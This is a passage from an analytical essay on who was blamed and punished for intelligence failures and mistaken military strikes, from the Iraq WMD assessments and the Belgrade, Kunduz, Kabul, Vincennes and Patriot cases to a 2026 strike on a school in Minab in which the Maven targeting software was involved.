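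Rovner's argument fits the American timing well, because Cheney claimed certainty before the agencies had written their estimate. The British evidence is more mixed. Butler said that further intelligence arrived during the spring and summer of 2002, and that the Joint Intelligence Committee kept warning ministers how limited it was. MI6 later lost confidence in much of the material from its human sources, but officials could not have known this when they firmed up their judgements. Rovner's account is also hard to prove from the files, because an analyst who anticipates what a leader wants may receive no instruction.

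These readings conflict less than they first appear to, because Jervis mainly explains why the analysts were wrong, while Pillar and Rovner mainly explain what leaders did with the analysis. The agencies' error gives leaders a fair excuse for believing that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but not for hiding disagreements, claiming that Iraq was a partner of al-Qaida, or ignoring the inspectors' results in early 2003. The error also does not settle whether an Iraqi stockpile would have justified an invasion.

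### The four questions

1. What did officials say had gone wrong? Bush and Blair both said that the intelligence had been wrong. Both also said that they had been right to remove Saddam, which made the error seem less important. Chilcot observed that Blair had changed his explanation: after the war he stressed Saddam's intention to acquire weapons, whereas before it he had stressed the weapons themselves.

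2. Whom or what did they blame? Bush's administration blamed the agencies fairly openly, and Cheney pointed to Tenet in particular. Blair was more careful. In the Tony Blair Institute's *Statement in Response to The Report of the Chilcot Iraq Inquiry* (2016), he accepts responsibility "without exception or excuse" and calls criticism of the intelligence services unfair. He also writes that he acted on the information he had, so the faulty intelligence remains part of his defence even though he does not blame the people who supplied it.

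3. Who suffered a penalty? Nobody lost a post as a formal punishment for the assessments or for the way leaders presented them. Tenet may have left partly because of them. The agencies faced reorganisation, and in the United States the CIA director lost the leadership of the wider intelligence community to a new official, although the attacks of September 2001 were the main reason. The leaders lost trust and some votes. Blaming human intelligence therefore seems to have protected decision-makers quite well, particularly while they still had elections to win.

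4. Did the government publish its findings? Yes, and in unusual detail. Butler's committee printed long extracts from secret assessments, and the American inquiries described the agencies' mistakes source by source. By contrast, the Pentagon has not released its findings on the Minab school strike. Publication did not produce penalties for Iraq, but it gave Jervis, Pillar, Rovner and the voters something to judge. The reports on the leaders' own conduct were the slowest to appear, five years after the invasion in the United States and thirteen in Britain.

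## Who was held to account for mistaken strikes before AI targeting

Public inquiries examined the Iraq assessments for years, but after a mistaken strike on one building or car, the organisation that made the error usually investigates itself, decides whom to punish and chooses how much to publish. Five American cases show how this worked before AI targeting. In Belgrade in 1999, Kunduz in 2015 and Kabul in 2021, people misjudged a target using information other people had gathered. In the other two cases, which involved older automation, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

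### Belgrade: the wrong building and an old database

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The attack killed three people and injured 27 (Dumbaugh, 2000, *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade*). The CIA had meant to nominate the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency, about 300 metres away, as the target.

Tenet (1999) explained the error to a US House committee in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*. The CIA knew the street address of the intended target, a Yugoslav agency's headquarters, but a bomber needs coordinates. An intelligence officer estimated them using a method soldiers learn for locating distant objects on land, working from three maps that didn't show the headquarters. The method gives only an approximate position, and the officer picked out the embassy by mistake.

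Several checks then failed. Staff searched databases for embassies, hospitals and other protected sites near the target, but the databases still listed the Chinese embassy at its pre-1996 address, four miles away. American diplomats had visited the new building, and some people at the CIA and the Pentagon knew where it was, but nobody consulted them. At three CIA meetings to review the nomination, nobody asked how the officer had found the location. Military reviewers compared the coordinates with a database entry for the same target, but the entry was also wrong, so the comparison could not reveal the error.

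One intelligence officer suspected that the building was not the arms agency. He was not involved in choosing targets and had heard of the nomination by chance. He called a military officer in Naples three days before the strike and called again on the day, when the aircraft was already on its way.

Tenet also explained why the databases were out of date, a fault also found in the Minab case. When agencies were short of staff, they often cut database work first, and the work was widely seen as unrewarding. This suggests that the error resulted more from managers' priorities than from one officer's bad luck.

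Officials quickly admitted that the embassy bombing was a mistake, whereas they went on defending the 1998 strike on the al-Shifa factory in Sudan. In a joint statement the next day, *U.S. Deeply Regrets Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, Cohen and Tenet (1999) called the bombing an error. Tenet later told the committee that the "ultimate responsibility" for the intelligence was his. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, told the same hearing that the military drops the bombs, so any failure was the military's. Both organisations were claiming the blame, contrary to what theories of blame avoidance would predict. But neither man offered to resign, and Tenet added that he would have approved the same file if his staff had brought it to him.

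Eleven months after the bombing, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers, one of them senior, according to *CIA sacks officer over China embassy bombing* (Dejevsky, 2000). Tenet commended the officer who had raised doubts, and kept his own job. *CIA-Embassy* (Swan, 2000) reported that the agency conceded people at all levels were to blame. All seven people penalized worked for the CIA. No penalty was announced for anyone in the military, although Hamre had spoken of the military's failure.

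A lawyer for one of the seven accused the CIA of making scapegoats under political pressure. A CIA operative later sued, saying that the agency had "falsely blamed" him and other mid-level and junior employees, according to the Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable*. He argued that his boss should have consulted people who knew Belgrade. This argument served his own interests, but Tenet had told Congress much the same about the failure to consult them.

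China had made punishing those responsible a condition for restoring normal relations. This probably mattered, but it was not the only cause, because Tenet had set up a board to consider discipline within weeks of the bombing. The CIA's *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), an internal memo, shows that by October the board had finished a preliminary review of individual employees and wanted some points clarified. Few victims of mistaken strikes have a government that can keep asking about such a board's progress.

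### Kunduz: sixteen people disciplined

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship attacked a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The attack killed 42 people.

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which then oversaw American forces in Afghanistan, published the investigation the following April. Its summary attributed the attack to human errors, made worse by equipment and procedural failures (CENTCOM, 2016). The crew were supporting American special forces and their Afghan partners, and were meant to fire on a building about 400 metres away that insurgents controlled. Neither the crew nor the troops on the ground realised that the aircraft was firing on a hospital.

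General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, said in a November 2015 briefing that the aircraft's targeting system had first directed the crew to an open field, so they looked for a building that matched a spoken description and found the hospital. When the aircraft later moved closer, he said, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept relying on the description.

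Three generals from outside Afghanistan led the investigation, and their team interviewed more than 65 witnesses. Campbell concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. He did not call these violations war crimes, because nobody had knowingly attacked a hospital.

The investigators identified 16 people whose conduct might deserve discipline, including a general. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016), one officer was suspended from command and had to leave Afghanistan, seven people received letters of reprimand, six went to counselling and two had to retrain. Nobody faced a criminal charge, but Burns (2016) pointed out in *16 blamed for mistakes in deadly U.S. attack on Afghan clinic* that these penalties could stall or end a career.

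MSF called the penalties "out of proportion to the destruction", according to WTVR's *16 punished for fatal bombing error* (2016). The charity had asked for an independent international inquiry and received no answer. Human Rights Watch, in a statement carried by ReliefWeb, wanted criminal investigators from outside the military chain of command. These objections are fair, because Campbell commanded the force that had made the error and also ordered the investigation, approved its findings and disciplined most of the people involved.

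Even so, Kunduz is hard to reconcile with the idea that individuals can't be held responsible when many people contribute to an error. The errors involved an aircrew, a ground force, several headquarters and faulty equipment, yet the investigators identified 16 people and what each had done. The military withheld their names from the public.

### Kabul: from "righteous strike" to nobody's fault

On 26 August 2021, as American forces were leaving Afghanistan, a bomber killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians at Kabul airport. Three days later, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. It killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a California-based aid group, and nine other people, seven of them children.

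On 1 September, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the attack. He said that the military had followed its procedures, that a second explosion suggested the car had contained explosives, and that at least one of the dead had helped the Islamic State's Afghan branch. He called it a "righteous strike". The Department of Defense's transcript, *Secretary of Defense Austin and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, marks the phrase as uncertain, but journalists heard it clearly enough to quote it to officials later.

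By 17 September the military had abandoned this account, after an investigation by *The New York Times* challenged it. In CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021), the transcript of a briefing, McKenzie calls the strike a mistake, apologises and says he is "fully responsible". He explains that the strike team had received more than 60 reports of threats in 36 hours, some of them conflicting, and that several mentioned a white Corolla. As many as six drones were watching a compound linked to the Islamic State when such a car arrived. The team followed it for eight hours and saw men load it with objects they took for explosives. The second explosion most likely came from a propane tank.

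McKenzie told reporters that "clearly the intelligence was wrong" about the car, which is only partly true. By his own account, the intelligence about the compound was good, and militants fired rockets from there the next day. The reports did not identify Ahmadi's car. The strike team, which was under McKenzie's command, decided that this Corolla was the dangerous one and then misread an aid worker's errands as preparations for an attack. Calling that an intelligence error wrongly suggests that the team had been given false information.

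He also gave two accounts of how much time was available. In his prepared remarks, he stressed that the strike was not rushed, suggesting that it was carried out with care. When reporters asked what the strike implied for future ones, he cited extreme time pressure, which seemed to be an excuse.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and in November blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). He found no violation of the law and no criminal negligence, and described an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, as quoted in Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). The Pentagon published a fact sheet but kept the report secret.

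Said left the question of discipline to commanders. Two of them reviewed his report and recommended none. One was McKenzie, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says*. McKenzie had declared himself fully responsible, yet he helped decide that nobody, himself included, would be disciplined. *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (Baldor, 2021) reports that the secretary of defense accepted the generals' proposals for better procedures. *No punishments for deadly US drone strike in Kabul* (Martinez, 2021) quotes the Pentagon's spokesman as saying he did not expect "issues of personal accountability".

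The military punished no one for the Kabul strike, and Human Rights Watch (2021) saw this as part of a repeated failure to respond to civilian deaths. The facts do not seem to have required that decision. The military might defend it by saying that an honest mistake under threat deserves no punishment, but it disciplined the crew at Kunduz, who had also made an honest mistake under pressure and had less time.

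### What the Vincennes's screens showed

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting small Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the ship's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles at it. All 290 people aboard died.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced combat system, which links a radar to computers, displays and missiles. Crootof blames the system's false label and the crew's deference to it, but the Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a different account. His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded second by second what the system detected and which buttons the operators pressed.

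According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), the radar data were accurate. The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily inside its normal air corridor and sending a civilian identification signal. The crew misidentified it because of a separate reading. Aircraft carry transponders that answer coded radio queries, and one type of answer, Mode II, is military. Soon after take-off, a sailor's console picked up a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The sailor had aimed the query at the airfield, and the console did not automatically move its aim to follow the airliner.

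The sailor announced an F-14, and the crew entered the aircraft in the system as one. The display may therefore have shown a fighter, as Crootof says, but only because the crew had labeled it that way. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft".

A worse misreading followed in the last minute or so, when a sailor repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own console should have shown it climbing. A medical team attributed this to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack perceive what fits that expectation. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the reports on without looking at the readout in front of him. He later testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people"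 whom he knew to be reliable. This is nearly the opposite of automation bias, because he trusted his colleagues over a machine that was right.

The equipment also contributed to the error. The large screens that the captain relied on could not show altitude, and Crowe recommended changing the displays. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, Aegis had also given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one, 4474, to a US Navy jet landing on a carrier far away. When the captain asked about track 4474, the crew told him that it was descending, which was true of the jet. If Cox is right, Aegis had the correct data, but reassigning the number made it easy to ask about the wrong aircraft. This could explain some of the false reports better than stress does.

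Cox also writes that the captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, concluded from a less advanced radar that the aircraft was an airliner. He did not share this because he assumed that the Vincennes, with Aegis, had a better picture. Trust in automation may therefore have contributed to the deaths, through the captain of the Sides rather than the crew of the Vincennes.

Crowe's first public account had been wrong in several respects. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he said the aircraft was diving, outside the air corridor and flying faster than Fogarty later established. He also said the Vincennes was in international waters, when it had entered Iranian waters.

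When the findings leaked, Time reported that the men had been blamed rather than the machines, but the men were not punished. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the false report that the aircraft was descending might have been decisive, and he issued a letter of censure to the officer who had passed it on. The letter was private and would not have gone on the officer's record. Crowe thought the false report had probably made little difference, and said the letter could not stay private after so much publicity. The secretary of defense had the letter withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

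Crowe mainly blamed Iran, for starting the sea battle and letting an airliner fly over it. He and the secretary said the crew's mistakes had not come from negligence, and they announced new displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The captain received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration, at the end of his tour.

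### Patriot: when the machine was wrong

The Patriot is a ground-based system that the US Army uses to shoot down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies what its radar detects and can recommend firing or, in automatic mode, fire by itself. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

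This time the computer made the identification error. A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, established that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew's screen showed such a missile flying straight at them. They sent a transponder query and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The Patriot system mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

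The British board examined the software, training and equipment as well as the actions of the soldiers who fired. It found that the software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad for conditions in Iraq. The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not easily check what other units were seeing. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

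The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, reached similar conclusions in a summary published in 2005. It described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, which made sense against a heavy missile attack but not in a sky full of friendly aircraft. It also noted that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had repeatedly performed poorly in exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

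That last finding undermines any claim that the deaths were unforeseeable, because people in the Army and the Pentagon knew about the fault and sent the system to war with it. Neither government is known to have punished anyone, including the crews and the officials who had left the fault in place.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares an operator who absorbs the blame for a failure to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash. The car's crumple zone protects the people inside, while the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. The operator is the most visible person at the moment of failure but may have had little control over it.

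One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Most accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish points out that the pilots had little practice at flying by hand because of automation, and then had to take over at the hardest moment.

A case fits her idea only if the public explanation focuses on the operator and the operator had less control than that explanation implies. The Vincennes meets the first condition. The Navy had reason to protect an expensive and controversial system, and Crowe stated that Aegis had performed as designed, while the inquiry described the sailors' errors in detail. Whether it meets the second is less clear. The officer who passed on the false altitude could have read the correct one on the console directly in front of him,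 but he did not cause the confusing track numbers, the missing altitude on the large screens or the lack of time. The sailors also bore only part of the blame that a crumple zone is supposed to absorb, because their superiors criticised their performance and then excused it.

The Patriot crews seem much better candidates. They had a minute to decide, and they had been trained to believe the symbol on the screen, which was false. Yet the inquiries mostly blamed the software, the training and the missing equipment. The British board's nationality may have helped the crews, since it had no reason to protect an American weapon, but the Defense Science Board worked for the Pentagon and also criticized the system. A moral crumple zone can form after an automated system fails, but these two cases give little reason to think that it usually does.

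The Belgrade case resembles a crumple zone, although it involved hardly any automation. A mid-level officer lost his job, while the agency's director kept his and the people who had neglected the databases for years were not named. The comparison is imperfect because a senior manager was also reprimanded and the dismissed officer may have had real control over the error. Still, blame can evidently fall on people below the top leadership even when automation plays little part.

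### The five cases compared

| Case | What officials said had gone wrong | Whom or what they blamed | Penalties | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | A poor method of locating the target, and outdated databases | CIA and Pentagon procedures, later seven CIA employees | One dismissal, six reprimands | Public testimony, without names |
| Kunduz, 2015 | The crew mistook a hospital for a building 400 metres away | Human error, with faulty equipment and procedures | 16 people disciplined, including a general; no charges | Report released, without names |
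| Kabul, 2021 | At first nothing; later, a mistaken reading of one car's movements | The intelligence and a "process breakdown" | None | Fact sheet only |
| Vincennes, 1988 | The crew misread accurate data under stress | Mainly Iran; the crew's errors were excused | None; one letter of censure withdrawn | Report released with deletions |
| Patriot, 2003 | The system classified friendly aircraft as missiles | Software, training and identification equipment | None known | Summaries |

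Automation did not consistently shift blame toward or away from operators. Officials attributed the Vincennes error to the ship's operators, but they attributed the Patriot errors to the people who had designed the system and trained its crews, rather than to the crews themselves. The inquiries' findings fit the evidence about the machines fairly well, since the Vincennes's system had given its operators correct data and the Patriot system had been wrong. Neither explanation led to a lasting penalty.

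Two of the three cases without such automation led to penalties, which might suggest that a machine in the chain protects people from punishment. With five cases this is weak evidence, and Kabul shows that officials can decide not to punish anyone even without a machine to blame. The time people had to decide may explain some of the difference. At the hearing on Belgrade, Representative Julian Dixon contrasted a pilot's split-second error, which arouses compassion, with an error made over weeks of planning. The captain of the Vincennes had less than a minute once the aircraft came close, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. But the team in Kabul had eight hours, and nobody was punished there either.

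Who decided the penalties seems to matter at least as much. Tenet judged his own agency, Campbell his own force, and McKenzie a strike for which he had just accepted responsibility. Crowe, whose first account of the airliner had been wrong, helped to cancel the only censure. In Bovens's terms, the actor and the forum were nearly the same. The clearest exception is the British board on the Tornado. It traced the error to its sources and was independent of the Americans who had fired, but it had no power to discipline any of them.

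## Whom officials blamed for the Minab school strike

In 1999 an outdated database did not show that the building the CIA had targeted in Belgrade was an embassy. Outdated data also contributed to the US strike on a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026. In the Minab case, the old record passed through Maven before the strike, so it tests more directly whether AI gives officials a new excuse.

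Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning. Teachers at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school decided to send pupils home and called their parents, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, a July investigation by the Associated Press (AP) published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Some parents had already collected their children when the missiles hit. The school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces, and the attack struck at least five buildings in the compound.

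The missiles were almost certainly American. ProPublica reported that the research group Bellingcat had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. In March, an unnamed US official told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026).

Estimates of the death toll differ. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, probably has the most reliable count, because it identified 157 of the dead by name. They were 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults, most of them school staff. Airwars puts the full toll between 157 and 168. NPR reported at least 165 dead, and O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156, including 120 children. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post story from 11 March,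 attributes a toll of at least 175 to Iranian state media, and Democratic senators gave the same figure in a July letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). CNN's Zachary Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites a state media count of 168 children and 14 adults. That count may be mistaken, because the AP found that state media gave 168 as the total.

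### An old record and the chances to correct it

The school building used to belong to the base. The Post found from satellite images that a wall had separated the two since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps, but American databases still listed the site as a military facility.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the main database of targets. A person familiar with the process told the Post that either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was probably responsible for updating this entry. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA because the agency concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. Those priorities may explain the neglect, but they do not make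 the responsible office hard to identify.

In 2019 an analyst noted that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the note in a digital tool that was not connected to the targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the database. Bloomberg reported the analyst's note in June 2026, and the senators cited it in their letter.

The people who managed the database had reason to expect such errors. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The fault was known before it killed anyone, as was the fault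 in the Patriot's identification equipment in 2003.

CNN's sources made a more serious allegation in July. They said senior commanders had seen database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, and had approved the strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. If this is true, those commanders can hardly say the intelligence misled them. Under the Joint Chiefs' 2016 standards, staff should have removed an expired target from the list until someone rechecked it. The senators added that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, so it was partly responsible for the rush.

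It is also unclear whether Central Command asked the intelligence agencies to vet the target, which is an optional step. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. But three people who knew the process told the Post that older targets may not have been vetted again, given the speed and scale of the operation. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the project that became Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

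### What Maven did and did not do

Maven does not seem to have originated the target. The fullest account of its role comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, who spoke to Bloomberg in September. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises their account. They said staff entered the site, still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. They also said that work on target lists that had once taken hours took minutes.

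This fits a former senior defence official's comment to the Post in March that it would be surprising if the facility had not already been on a target list. In Santoro's terms, the error looks more like bad data than a bad system. Maven gave an old mistake a high priority and moved it through the targeting process quickly.

Accounts differ on what Claude did in the wider campaign. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps other software to identify points of interest. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Claude scans and summarises documents. None of these accounts establishes that Claude handled the file on the school.

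The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some people at Central Command had relied on Maven too much. Some users expected it to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is not clear why. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and denied that any evidence pointed to its software. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data.

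If both sides are right, some users thought the software was checking the records, while the company thought that was the military's job. Something similar happened in Belgrade, where each reviewer trusted the previous check. Software probably makes this mistake easier to make, because a clean-looking recommendation doesn't show whether a person or program has checked the underlying record. But the mistake can still be traced to the people who trained the users and those who accepted a targeting system with no function for catching old data.

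Such a function was evidently possible, because Palantir added features after the strike that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians, and so don't get them. On this account, whoever wrote the Pentagon's requirements bears much of the blame.

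The new features could prevent another strike like the one in Minab, since a comparison with Google Maps might have raised doubts about this target. They could also encourage the same trust that the officials criticised. Before the strike, some users wrongly assumed that Maven checked for outdated records. Now that it does, users have a better reason to skip their own check, and an error that the software misses may get through more easily.

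The leaks are in some tension. If the databases displayed warnings, as CNN's sources said, it matters less that Maven did not. The two accounts may describe different people. Junior staff may have trusted Maven when they built the list, and senior commanders may have overridden the warnings when they approved it. In that case, "over-reliance on AI" would describe only the junior staff's part in the failure.

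### Who blamed whom

Some of the people who assigned or denied blame spoke on the record:

- On 7 March, President Trump told reporters that the strike "was done by Iran", whose munitions he called very inaccurate. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, was standing next to him and said only that the matter was under investigation.
- On 9 March, Trump suggested that "Iran or somebody else" might have fired a Tomahawk, because the United States sells them to other countries.
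- On 10 March, Hegseth accused Iran of firing missiles from schools and hospitals. When the Post asked about this claim, his office referred it back to what he had already said.
- On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, praised the AI tools used in the campaign and said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.
- In June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that he did not know what role Claude had played. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), he called the strike "a really terrible thing" but said that the use had not broken Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.
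- In late June, Trump said that there had been missiles "flying all over the place" and that "I don't think it was us."
- In mid-July, Trump accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was a possible cause. He also suggested that images of American missile fragments at the site might be "AI generated", which Zhang (2026), in *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children*, took as a refusal to accept responsibility.
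- In September, Palantir denied through its spokesperson that there was evidence against its software.
- On 11 October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, rejected the idea of AI picking targets: "That's not what's happening." Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, reports the interview.
- In late November, Iran accused the United States of using Maven and Claude in its attacks, according to International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026).

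Others gave their accounts anonymously:

- On 11 March, US officials told The New York Times and the Post that American forces had probably hit the school because of outdated or mistaken intelligence.
- On 18 March, former military officials told Albergotti that the people who gather intelligence and build target lists were to blame, not AI.
- In July, CNN's sources blamed senior commanders for ignoring the warnings.
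- In September, officials involved in the review told Bloomberg about bad intelligence, old satellite images and over-reliance on Maven.

On the record, senior officials denied the strike, cast doubt on the evidence or declined to comment. Almost everything the public has learned from inside the government about the strike's causes came from people who would not give their names. Those people may have wanted to draw attention away from their own part in it, whether they were officers who had trusted Maven or commanders who had acted in haste.

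No senior official appears to have publicly blamed AI for the strike. The president mentioned AI, but as a reason to distrust the evidence that the United States was responsible. Disputing responsibility was a more basic defence than blaming the intelligence, because a government that denies carrying out a strike has no error to explain.

Officials also had a good reason not to blame Maven. AI may be a convenient excuse in theory, but they had just boasted about using it. In January, Hegseth had promised an "AI-first" strategy. Klare reports that on 12 March, while the strike was under investigation, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told a Palantir conference about Maven's uses in the war. Blaming the software would have meant blaming their own policy. Cooper's promise that humans make the final decision would also have made it awkward for Central Command to say later that the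 machine had decided.

At first, mostly people outside the government raised the possibility that AI was involved. Albergotti describes an "immediate rush to blame AI", which he links to reports that US forces had used Claude in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to the Pentagon's public quarrel with Anthropic. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth in March to ask what part Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the site. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the strike on its *Palantir* page with the label "purportedly". It was reasonable to ask about AI, which is different from blaming it, because the Pentagon's own investigators were looking into whether AI models or other software had caused the error.

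Albergotti's sources argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. They may be right that AI did not misread the site. Albergotti concluded in March that the speculation about AI had been wrong, but the September leaks partly revived it. The leaks suggested that AI did not mistake the school for a base, but that some staff trusted it to catch such mistakes.

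Palantir and Anthropic discussed their part in the campaign's success more readily than their part in the error. Both declined to comment to the Post in March. That month, in Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*, Sankar credited "the sophistication of the technology" and the quality of American troops for 2,000 strikes in 48 hours. Anthropic, which was suing the administration, cited press reports that the military had used its tools in the attack on Iran hours after moving against the company. Both companies later denied responsibility for the school strike, which was consistent with their earlier statements, since software can speed up a campaign without causing a particular error. But the speed mattered because, according to Bloomberg's sources, the pace of more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours left less time for extra checks.

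In October, Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. That is about 14 seconds per strike, too little time for anyone to examine a building's history. But he was talking about planning, and other people may spend longer checking the targets.

Cooper and Amodei both stressed that a human makes the final decision. The government has not said who made it for the school. A former official told the Post that a three-star officer would usually approve such a target. It should be easy to find out who approved this one, and the investigators presumably know.

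### How "over-reliance" became "the Pentagon blames AI"

On 20 September, International Business Times UK published *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), and a newsletter by Erfan (2026) ran *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Anyone who saw only these headlines would think that officials had done exactly what critics of military AI fear.

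Erfan's newsletter links to the Bloomberg investigation published two days earlier, and the International Business Times UK article describes the same unreleased review as Bloomberg. Bloomberg's sources were officials involved in that review who were not authorised to publish it. Officially, the Pentagon said the strike was still under investigation, and its spokesperson declined to say more.

The headlines also changed what the officials had said. The officials had named people's over-reliance on AI as one cause, alongside bad intelligence and outdated images. Both articles mention these other causes and the staff cuts below their headlines. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, was more careful and told readers that some details rested on officials' accounts because the full investigation was still unpublished.

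So the leaks are some evidence that investigators considered trust in AI a cause of the strike, but not that the US government used AI as an excuse. If the Pentagon eventually publishes a report that focuses on Maven, with little about the commanders who approved the target, that could be evidence of an excuse.

### The cuts to civilian-protection staff

Hegseth's decisions about staff are easier to trace than anything that happened inside Maven. The Pentagon created the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in late 2022 at the direction of Congress, and Hegseth later cut it sharply. Bloomberg reported in September that teams working on civilian harm across the department had shrunk by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody on these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

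Wes Bryant, who led the centre's work on assessing civilian harm, told the AP that the cuts had stopped its staff from updating the no-strike lists of protected sites. He said it was well known in the Pentagon that the list was out of date. A former Pentagon official, speaking anonymously, called the bombing a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

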